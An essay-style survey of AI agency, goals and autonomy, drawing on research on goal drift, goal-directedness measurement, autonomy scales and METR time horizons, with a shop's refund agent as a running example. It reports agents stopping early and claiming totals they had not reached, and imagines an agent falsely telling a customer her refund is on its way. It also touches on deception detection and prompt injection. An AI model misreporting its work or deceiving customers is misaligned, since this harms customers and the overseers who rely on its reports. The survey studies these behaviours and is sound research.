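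Since no one can examine every policy a generator might produce, Foster recommends enforcing the important limits outside the generator, in a smaller mechanism that engineers can verify. Liu and colleagues describe the same separation in Claude Code, where the permission checks run in code that a manipulated model can't override.

But limits don't make an agent good at its task. An online shop's engineers have to make sure that no sequence of clicks breaks the site, but they don't have to make sure customers choose well. If the shop uses an agent to handle refunds, they are also responsible for how well the agent chooses. An agent that makes only permitted calls, within its turn limit and below its spending cap, can still refund the wrong order or leave the customer without an answer.

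Ark's development shows that the loop does little to determine the next step. Valente first used two open-weight models, which often failed to follow Ark's required format or write reliable patches, and got better and more stable results after switching to the commercial model. When the model proposed changes to files it had never read, Valente added an instruction to the prompt, which is 33 lines long. The 18-line loop specifies that some tool will run next, but not which one or why. The 1.6% estimate for Claude Code is similarly limited as a measure of where decisions come from, because it counts lines of code and the model's parameters aren't in the codebase.

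Cao accepts that an agent is software but says it differs in that its decision logic arises during the run. This position is better than claiming that agents fall outside software engineering. Whether agents need new engineering tools is a separate question. LangChain, which sells such tools, argues that the need for them grows as the model controls more of the system. Foster points to gaps in existing methods, including the difficulty of tracing an agent's failures and of preventing it from treating the data it reads as instructions. These gaps concern the model's choices, which the familiar code around it can limit but doesn't determine.

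### Mixed designs

Most systems in use combine the two approaches. *Measuring Agents in Production* found that 16 of its 20 case studies used structured workflows in which people had defined the sequence of tasks. Teams chose this to keep the systems controllable and reliable. Ou recommends fixed code for steps with clear requirements, and a model where the system must interpret messy input or choose what to do next. Using an agent where a workflow would do adds needless unpredictability, but a fixed path fails when the input changes in a way its designers didn't expect.

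The shop could build its refund system this way. A fixed pipeline would label the email, find the order, apply the written rules and pay. Only the step that finds the order would be agentic, with three read-only search tools and at most five calls. That step has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 possible sequences of one to five tools, and none of them can move money. The search could find the kettle under the customer's name, and the rules would then determine whether it qualifies for a refund. But the rules check only the date, price and reason, so if the search returns a different customer's recent $40 order, the pipeline may pay a refund on it.

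AutoCodeRover, one of the systems that Rombaut examined, has a similar design for fixing bugs. Code sets the order of its stages. In the search stage, the model can choose among eight tools for up to 15 rounds, but the tools can only search or read. In a later stage, the model is asked to write a fix without any tools. Another system, Prometheus, lets the model choose tools within each stage, while code determines when to move on, for example by checking whether an earlier stage reproduced the bug. In the editing stage, the model can edit files, but in the stage that verifies the fix, it can only run commands.

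Code can also control just the last step. The agent in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) can either run Python code or submit an answer. The model chooses which to do, but the harness rejects a submission unless the most recent run finished without an error. After a rejection, the model receives an explanation and can try again. This check guarantees that the agent ran some code successfully, but not that the answer is correct.

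An agent can be a step in a larger fixed loop. *Harness Engineering* traces the term "loop engineering" to June 2026. The term means writing outer loops that prompt an agent, check its work and run it again without a person writing each prompt. The model chooses the steps within each run, and code written by people determines whether the agent runs again.

Agents and pipelines are hardest to tell apart when the model writes the control flow as code. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, in which the model writes a script that coordinates up to 1,000 other agents, with 16 running at a time. Once it starts, the script sets the order of the work as a pipeline's code does. But a model wrote it during the run for one task, and possibly no person has read it. Foster's definition fits this case better than the simple contrast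 between fixed and chosen steps, because a policy generator can output a whole plan as well as a single action.

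## What it means for a system to have a goal

The refund agent has a goal in at least one sense, because its instructions contain the words "resolve this request". But the shop could add the same words to the top of its payroll program without changing how the program runs. Franklin and Graesser accepted any purpose that a designer had built in. Stricter accounts variously define a goal as a state inside the system that causes its actions, a useful assumption for predicting the system, or a pattern in how the system would respond if circumstances changed.

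### Beliefs, desires and the intentional stance

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) describes a common view in philosophy that agency is the capacity for intentional action, which is action caused by mental states such as beliefs and intentions. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about. The kettle's owner wrote to the shop because she wanted her money back and believed the shop could refund it, and she wouldn't have written if she had lacked either the desire or the belief.

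Whether the refund agent has beliefs depends on what a belief is, and Ward describes two theories. Dispositionalists hold that believing something means being disposed to act in certain ways, so researchers could settle the question by observing the agent's behaviour. Representationalists require an internal representation of the fact, so researchers would have to look inside the model. Ward thinks supporters of either theory could attribute beliefs to some AI systems.

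*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language-model agents can have beliefs and desires under a wide range of theories. One reason is that these agents reason in English sentences that play much the same role as beliefs and desires do in everyday explanations of behaviour. The paper concedes that psychofunctionalists may disagree, because they define mental states by their role in scientific psychology and these systems are built very differently from people.

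The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to describe such systems without settling these disputes. As Abel and colleagues summarise him, an observer can take three stances towards a system. In the physical stance, the observer predicts the refund agent's behaviour from the currents in its chips, which nobody could do in practice. In the design stance, the observer predicts it from how the agent is meant to work, for example that the harness will call the model again after a tool call. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the agent as having beliefs and desires. If the observer assumes that the agent wants to find the order and now believes that the email address won't help, they can predict that it will try the customer's name.

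For Dennett, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system by definition. Shoham's light switch fails this test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises that the stance is a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what the system is like. On this reading, a shop manager can say that the agent "wants" to close the case without claiming that anything inside the agent resembles wanting.

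### A mouse on ice

The intentional stance leaves a lot to the observer's judgement. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a more precise test based on cause and effect. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as effectively as if someone had designed it to, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

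Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. With probability *p* = 0.75 it moves the way it chose, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse can reach the cheese by moving as intended or by slipping towards it, so its chances are:

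*right*: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

*left*: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

A mouse that wants cheese should go right. If someone moves the cheese so that *q* = 0.1, the mouse should go left. The advantage of going right is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), which is 0.4 originally and −0.4 after the cheese moves. Making the ice so slippery that *p* = 0.25 also reverses the choice. If both changes happen together, they cancel out and the mouse should go right again. An animal that turns right out of habit would do equally well in the original setting, but it would still turn right after either change alone, when a mouse that wants cheese should go left.

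The mouse has to know about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest that it could learn through repeated trials with the new arrangement. If someone secretly moved the cheese for a single trial, the mouse would still go right, but this wouldn't be evidence that it lacks a goal.

The test can also help identify the goal. Suppose the experimenter starts giving the mouse cheese regardless of where it ends up. A mouse that cares only about cheese will stop adjusting to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

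*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in a related way that can be tested through behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) illustrates the test with a user who tells GPT-4 that he is having a heart attack. GPT-4 tells him to call an ambulance. If it gives different advice once he says that an ambulance is already on its way, then it intended its first answer to get him to call one. The shop could test its agent similarly by telling it that a colleague has already refunded the kettle. If the agent was requesting the payment so that the customer would get her money, it should drop the request.

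For Kenton and colleagues, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on what the system includes. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, an installed thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

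For most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, Kenton and colleagues consider the training process an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. They generally don't consider the trained policy an agent, because it is frozen once training ends and won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

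### An agent told that its tools have changed

The refund agent's model is frozen too, but the agent could still reverse its choice as the mouse did. Suppose the shop swaps two tools, so that "refund" now sends a replacement and "replace" now pays money, and adds a sentence to the agent's context explaining the swap. If the agent then calls "replace" for a customer who wants her money back, it has reversed its choice without any change to its parameters. The refund pipeline would keep calling "refund" and sending replacements to customers who had asked for money until someone edited its code.

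Whether the notice changes the agent's policy depends on what "policy" means. If it means how the agent handles refund requests in this shop, the notice has reversed it. If it means what the agent would do in every possible context, the policy is unchanged, because the model and harness are one fixed function and the notice is a new input to it. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell people about a change in ordinary language. The same is true of a language-model agent. The most sensible reading of their test is that the agent passes for the changes it can learn about and act on correctly. Experiments are needed to find out how many changes that covers.

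*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case but changed the goal instead of the tools. A model managed a simulated stock portfolio for 15 steps with instructions to maximise profit. The experimenters then changed its standing instructions to minimising emissions and left the record of its earlier trades in place. GPT and Gemini models from 2025 reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although Claude was much better at switching with its reasoning mode turned on.

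Other experiments changed the tools without telling the agent, so they also test whether it notices. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives tools meaningless names, and agents have to find out by trial and error what each one does. In one condition, some names switch to different tools between tasks. On average, 15 models completed 32% of five-task episodes without the switches and 23% with them. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode in both conditions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 45% to zero.

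Toh and colleagues found that agents often kept testing beliefs that no longer held, or tried every tool in turn. The tool names had rotated in a cycle, so there was a shorter method. If the name that used to read files now checks the network, an agent can next try the name that used to check the network, and so on until it has traced the whole cycle. More reasoning mostly made the agents search more exhaustively. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), which compared seven models on pairs of familiar and altered software tasks, found that extra reasoning often helped agents adapt, but not for every model.

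Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents several groups of interchangeable tools and silently changed which group worked. Ye scored each agent by multiplying the shares of its calls that went to the working group after each change, so two shares of 0.5 give 0.25. GPT-5.5 completed most tasks but scored only 0.14, largely because it kept calling other groups as well. Adding an instruction to reuse whatever last succeeded and switch after a failure raised its score to 0.86. The same instruction raised the score of a weaker model, MiMo-V2.5, only from 0.13 to 0.15, so the models clearly differed in how much the guidance changed their behavior. The instruction didn't tell the agents when a change had happened, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents that are told.

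### Whether agency depends on the frame

The thermostat counted as an agent only when considered together with its designers. Abel and colleagues argue that every judgement about agency depends on such choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from a common definition, under which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it, and argue that each of these conditions depends on a choice that someone has to make independently.

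The physicist Niels Bohr illustrated the boundary problem with a person holding a stick. The stick may be part of the actor or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. The same question applies to the refund agent's memory of past customers and the payroll program's file of totals.

A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its own fall. Whether a system is the source of its action depends on which causes the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds agents relative to the variables in the causal model. A model of the shop that includes only "email arrives" and "refund paid" has no variable for the agent's choice.

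A system's goals are hard to identify because an observer can find a goal that fits any behaviour. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers face a mathematical version of this problem when they try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because no action is then better than another. Ruling out such answers requires a further principle, such as preferring goals that are simple or that help predict what the system will do.

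The fourth choice is what counts as adapting. A policy that gives a different output for each input, but always the same output for the same input, adapts if any change in output counts and is fixed if its response to the same input has to change. The objection about the refund agent's frozen model was a disagreement about this choice.

The distinction between agents and pipelines need not be arbitrary, even though it depends on choices that Abel and colleagues call arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but police can enforce a speed limit because everyone measures speed relative to the road. Two people who disagree about the refund agent may only need to say which frame they are using. The table shows the results of Kenton and colleagues' test with two different boundaries. The verdicts on the thermostat and the trained policy are theirs, and the other two extend their reasoning.

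| System | Adapts by itself once in use? | Adapts if its makers or training are included? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes |
| Frozen policy from reinforcement learning | Generally not | Yes |
| Refund pipeline | Only where someone wrote a branch for the change | Yes |
| Refund agent | Yes, for changes it learns about and handles correctly | Yes |

With the wider boundary, all four systems pass, so it doesn't distinguish between them. That boundary suits someone asking why the thermostat works so well. With the narrower one, the refund agent differs from the rest, which matters to a shop that has changed its tools and needs to know whether anyone has to rewrite code. The choice of frame isn't arbitrary here, because it depends on the shop's purpose. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that Dennett's stance could become a principle for choosing, favouring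 frames that predict or explain more.

Stating the frame won't settle every dispute, because two observers who draw the same boundary may still disagree about whether an agent that adapts to half of all changes has a goal or has it only half the time.

### Whether language-model agents have stable goals

Some researchers think language-model agents fall short of having goals in any frame. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that an agent must be stable before anyone can attribute a goal to it. An observer must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings and recognise it as the same agent throughout a run and across runs. Its description and behaviour must also be free of contradictions.

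They identify four features of language models that undermine this stability. The models keep nothing between calls, their outputs involve chance, small changes in wording can greatly change what they do, and everything reaches them as text. For instance, if the order database is down and a badly written tool returns "no orders found", the refund agent's model has no other way to detect the outage.

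Two of these features are weaker evidence against an agent having a goal than Perrier and Bennett suggest. The model's lack of memory matters less because the harness, which is part of the agent, keeps the messages. Perrier and Bennett grant that such a record improves consistency, but object that someone can cut or rearrange it. This means that the shop could damage the agent's goal by damaging its records, not that the agent never had one. Randomness in the outputs also matters less if it affects only how the agent pursues its goal. An agent that searches by name on Monday and by phone number on Tuesday may be pursuing the same goal on both days.

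Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem because it can change what the agent pursues. Researchers have measured this as goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from the goal it was given. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found some drift in every agent it tested, and signs that agents increasingly copied patterns in their own context late in long runs.

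Menon and colleagues repeated the trading simulation from that report with newer models. An agent had to maximise profit for a fictional hedge fund over 30 steps, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed it to favour low emissions. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1, and when all the money was invested, the score was the share in stocks that went against the goal. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but every newer model stayed at or very near zero.

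The newer models then took over a portfolio from a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted, with the same instructions and ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it effectively. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in this test, but only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across all the settings. These models date from 2025 and their successors may do better, but the result matters for anyone who replaces the model in an agent while keeping its history.

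Perrier and Bennett go too far in claiming that language-model agents struggle to satisfy any definition of agency. Kenton and colleagues' test doesn't require an agent to stay the same from one run to the next, and models that withstood 30 steps of pressure were pursuing something fairly steadily. But Perrier and Bennett don't oppose using such agents, and they sensibly recommend measuring how stable an agent's identity and behaviour are before, during and after deployment.

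List draws the opposite conclusion from much the same technology. As part of a larger argument that AI systems could have free will, he argues that there are good reasons to view many of them as agents with beliefs and desires. He borrows the intentional stance from Dennett, for whom being predictable from that stance is what makes something an intentional system. List instead treats this predictability as evidence of a real capacity inside the system, much as physicists accept that gravity exists because assuming it explains so much.

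List considers the objection that a language model may contradict itself from one prompt to the next, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. Following Levinstein and Herrmann, he replies that a model trained only to predict text might still develop beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict. He agrees with them that whether this has happened is largely an empirical question. He also answers the objection that a model is only an algorithm. He argues that a person is also a biophysical system, and that describing a person in terms of neurons doesn't make a description in terms of reasons false.

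*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* denies that a system has real mental states just because it is useful to describe it that way, and says that claims about artificial intentionality need independent support. List's argument is stronger than this suggests, because he treats explanatory success as evidence rather than proof. But that evidence depends on how well the attributed goal predicts the system's behavior. When Qwen3-235B inherited a drifting portfolio, its trades continued the pattern in its context, which someone relying on its stated goal of profit would have failed to predict. By List's standard, this counts against attributing the profit goal to that agent in that run.

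### Measuring goal-directedness

An agent that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (*actual* − *random*) / (*full use* − *random*)

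Here *actual* is the model's average result, *random* is the result of choosing actions at random, and *full use* is an estimate of what the model would achieve if it applied all its relevant abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm, full use would give 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A weak model can score 1 if it uses all the relevant abilities it has.

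The researchers estimated full use of a model's abilities by testing each ability separately. In one task, a model could measure blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement contained random error, so several measurements gave a better estimate. The researchers first asked models to estimate one block's height, then gave them the tower task, in which measuring was only the first step. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block in the tower task. In another task of this kind, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor tower.

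Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four kinds of task, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell short of what full use of its abilities would have achieved. The tests date from March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, so the scores are out of date. The method measures only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model whose training rewarded short answers may have stopped taking measurements because it was pursuing brevity instead.

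*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured persistence by asking agents to collect a set number of items from software projects. A separate program counted only distinct, valid items. Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.4 completed many tasks when the target was 50 items, but only three of nine in each condition when it was 100. Agents stopped early, submitted the same item twice or reported a total they hadn't reached.

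In one setup, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 16.7% of tasks with a standard harness and 77.8% with one that recorded what the agent had submitted, filtered out duplicates and prevented it from finishing early. The much weaker GPT-4.1 mini reached 72.2% with the same help, more than twice GPT-5.4's best result with a standard harness. Persistence towards a goal is therefore a property of the whole agent, not just its model, so a long, persistent run is poor evidence of what the model alone would pursue.

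These measurements cover only behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that such methods break down when goals are vague, when the agent is uncertain, or when several agents interact. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internal activity. In the tests, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, had to find its way to a goal square in grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15.

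Rotating or reflecting a grid didn't significantly change the model's performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task and not to a familiar layout. It also did well when it had to fetch a key to open a door. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. They suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress, and that the instruction in its prompt didn't fully override this.

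They then trained small classifiers to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. The reconstructed maps were blurry but usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. An observer watching only the moves might have concluded that the model was not pursuing the goal, when it may have been pursuing it with an inaccurate map.

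A representationalist would ask for this kind of evidence, but it has gaps. The model's moves agreed with the real grid about 87% of the time, against 82.5% for the reconstruction. Altering the model's internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once. The researchers therefore leave open whether the maps they found cause the moves, as the mental-state view requires.

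*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the reasoning a model writes before it acts helps to cause the action. In one experiment, the researchers inserted the model's second-choice action into its reasoning. That action became the model's first choice every time when the model had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more. The reasoning therefore has less effect when the model strongly prefers one action. This resembles List's condition that an agent's mental states must make a difference to what it does. But it doesn't show that the text is a belief, because inserted words could also change the actions of a model that had no beliefs.

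### Decisions that depend on mental states

The shop can make most decisions about its agent without knowing whether the agent wants anything. A $50 refund limit, for example, has the same effect either way. Experiments can show whether the agent adapts to a change of tools, which the shop has to know to decide whether someone needs to rewrite code. They can also show whether the agent stops early, which the shop has to know to decide whether it can work through a backlog of 100 complaints alone.

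Deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something the deceiver takes to be false, so detecting deception depends on knowing what a system believes and wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this is hard to establish for a language model. People can infer what a dog believes about unattended food from how it behaves, because they already know it wants the food. With a language model, they are often unsure of both its beliefs and its goals, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. If the model only produces text, they also have no actions to compare with its words.

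A developer can compare what an agent says with what it does. If the refund agent tells a customer that her money is on its way but never requests the payment, its trace contains the contradiction. The shop owes her the refund whatever the explanation, but the developer has to know whether the model made a mistake or sent the message to get her to stop writing. A mistake calls for a clearer tool, while a message sent for that purpose calls for a change in training. The developer could apply the ambulance test by rerunning the case with a note that the customer has already closed her complaint. If the false message disappears, that would be evidence of an intention in the behavioural sense, which is enough to choose the repair.

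Behavioural evidence may not be enough to decide how people should treat the agent itself. *AI Wellbeing* links whether language-model agents have beliefs and desires to whether their lives can go well or badly for them. Deciding whether to blame an agent morally raises a similar difficulty. Ward treats agency, understanding other minds and self-awareness as three necessary conditions for being a person, and finds the evidence on current systems inconclusive. He writes that if some AI systems are persons, trying to control and align them might be ethically untenable. A shop that switches off its refund agent every night, or deletes the agent's memory of a customer, is assuming that the agent is not a person.

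## Autonomy: ability, permission and practice

An agent's autonomy is the degree to which it acts without direction or approval from a person. The refund agent has more autonomy when it pays a customer by itself than when it waits for someone at the shop to approve the payment, though its goal is the same in both cases. People use the word "autonomy" for at least three things, each of which can change while the other two stay the same: the length of task a system can finish alone (its ability), how much its deployer lets it do without approval (its permission), and how much it actually does unsupervised (its practice).

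Suppose the shop replaces the agent's model with a stronger one that can sort out an order split across three deliveries. If staff still approve every refund, the agent has more ability but no more permission, and people check as much of its work as before. Suppose instead that the shop keeps the old model and raises the refund limit from $50 to $500. The agent now has more permission, but if every complaint that month is about a $40 kettle, it does nothing unsupervised that it wasn't doing already. Practice can also change while the model and the limit stay the same. A manager may have been reading the agent's cases as they run and stepping in when one looks wrong. If that manager goes on holiday without a replacement, nobody monitors the cases.

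Autonomy also differs from agency. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator. If it processes large numbers of sums in the background without supervision, it has high autonomy but low agency, because it can do so little. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The payroll program is an extreme case of the first kind. It can run for years without anyone's involvement, but it would probably fail Kenton and colleagues' test for being an agent.

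### Levels borrowed from driving

Graded scales of automation are older than today's agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The Society of Automotive Engineers later graded cars from no driving automation to full automation. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapted that scale to AI agents in general. Its levels describe how a system and its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, divide the work.

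| Level | What the system can do alone | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 None | Nothing | Dictates every action |
| A.1 Restricted | A single task | Directly oversees all the others |
| A.2 Partial | A range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take over at any time |
| A.3 Intermediate | Most tasks | Provides input for critical decisions |
| A.4 High | All tasks, in certain circumstances | Oversees it when those circumstances don't hold |
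| A.5 Full | All tasks | Nothing |

The refund agent would be at about A.3 if staff had to approve every payment, and closer to A.4 if it could pay up to $50 without approval and passed larger cases to staff.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add three dimensions, each also graded from 0 to 5. Efficacy depends on how much an agent can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, physical or "mediated" (the agent affects the world only through people). An agent that can make small changes in the physical world scores E.3, the same as one that can make substantial changes through people. Goal complexity rises from a single goal that the agent pursues directly, to goals with many subgoals that it must order and balance, to goals it generates itself. Generality is the range of tasks an agent can handle, from one game to every mental task people can do.

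They use the four dimensions to profile AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go; Waymo, a self-driving car; and two language models, one from 2022 and one from 2024.

| Dimension | Waymo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (A) | A.4 | A.3 | A.3 | A.2 |
| Efficacy (E) | E.4 | E.3 | E.1 | E.2 |
| Goal complexity (GC) | GC.4 | GC.4 | GC.2 | GC.3 |
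| Generality (G) | G.2 | G.3 | G.1 | G.3 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same level of autonomy but differ in most other respects. AlphaGo chooses its moves without help but needs people to start and end its games and deal with technical problems. It can only affect a game of Go, whereas Claude could operate a web browser and send instructions to other software. The Waymo car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, because it only drives. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that adding tools to a system or deploying it differently can change its scores even if the underlying model is the same.

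The refund agent is hard to place on the efficacy scale. Nobody has to carry out its payments, so its environment isn't mediated, but it doesn't handle physical objects either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Claude E.3 on the scale because it acted mostly through people but could also act more directly through other software. Agents such as Codex and OpenAI's dots now do much of their work in this gap between the categories.

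### Levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name their five levels after what the user does, and illustrate them with a single agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same. The user also makes the same request at each level, asking for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

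- **L1, operator.** The user plans and directs the work. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
- **L2, collaborator.** The user and the agent divide up the plan, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over.
- **L3, consultant.** The agent leads and asks about the user's preferences. The user can comment and request changes but may have no way to take over.
- **L4, approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it can't get past an obstacle, needs a password or wants to take an action that requires approval.
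- **L5, observer.** The user can read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise affect the work.

The example supports their main claim, that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent can operate at a low level of autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action, and a weak one can operate at a high level on a simple task. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer who gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment would have to renew the certificate.

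### Where the scales disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the three meanings of autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as a capacity to act without outside direction or control, which is closest to ability. Lassiter and Bent's survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines it the same way and treats it as one of five dimensions of being an agent. Feng and colleagues' definition is closer to permission, as is the scale in *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), whose five levels depend on how people and AI divide authority. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses autonomy in the sense of practice, treating it as a characteristic of a deployment, which the model's behaviour, the user's oversight and the product's design all influence.

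Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table of autonomy levels combines what a system can do with what people let it do, so the same system can fit two levels. If the refund agent could handle every case correctly but staff still approved each payment, its ability to do everything without oversight would suggest A.5, but its dependence on its principal for critical decisions would suggest A.3.

The scales also differ on whose involvement counts. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. For the refund agent, this is the customer, who only has to supply her order number, so the agent looks like L4. The shop's staff don't count as users, however closely they supervise the agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "principal" fits a customer-service agent better, because the shop sets the limits and pays for mistakes.

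*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades systems much as Ou does, by how much of the program's flow the model controls. At the top of its scale, the model writes new code and runs it. A coding agent that asks its user to approve every command would be at the top of this scale but near the bottom of Feng and colleagues' scale, which measures what the user does.

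Researchers have proposed two ways to find an agent's level of autonomy. Stein, Cihon and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, score the code that runs an agent for potential impact and oversight, without the cost and danger of running the agent. Feng and colleagues object that you can't tell from code how a user and an agent interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user gives it more help in each round until it passes. The help it needed determines its level.

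This procedure doesn't match the paper's own definition, because it measures the least help an agent needs, which is a form of ability. An agent that passes the test without help counts as L5, even if its developers designed it to ask for approval before every payment. A certificate would instead have to establish how much the agent does without asking.

### Measuring ability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of ability. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to complete self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It runs each agent six times on each task and then fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

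*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *P*(*t*) is the agent's predicted chance of success, *h* is its time horizon, the value of *t* at which that chance is one half, and *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. If *b* were 1, an agent with an eight-hour horizon would have an 80% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour one.

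In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR (2025) estimated that the best models had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the figure would have reached about six hours by November 2026, but progress was faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would turn 50 minutes into more than a day over the same period. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones.

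The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could mean anything from about four to 23 hours. Tenfold increases in the horizon also don't all represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

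A horizon is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Models do worse on tasks where success is harder to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

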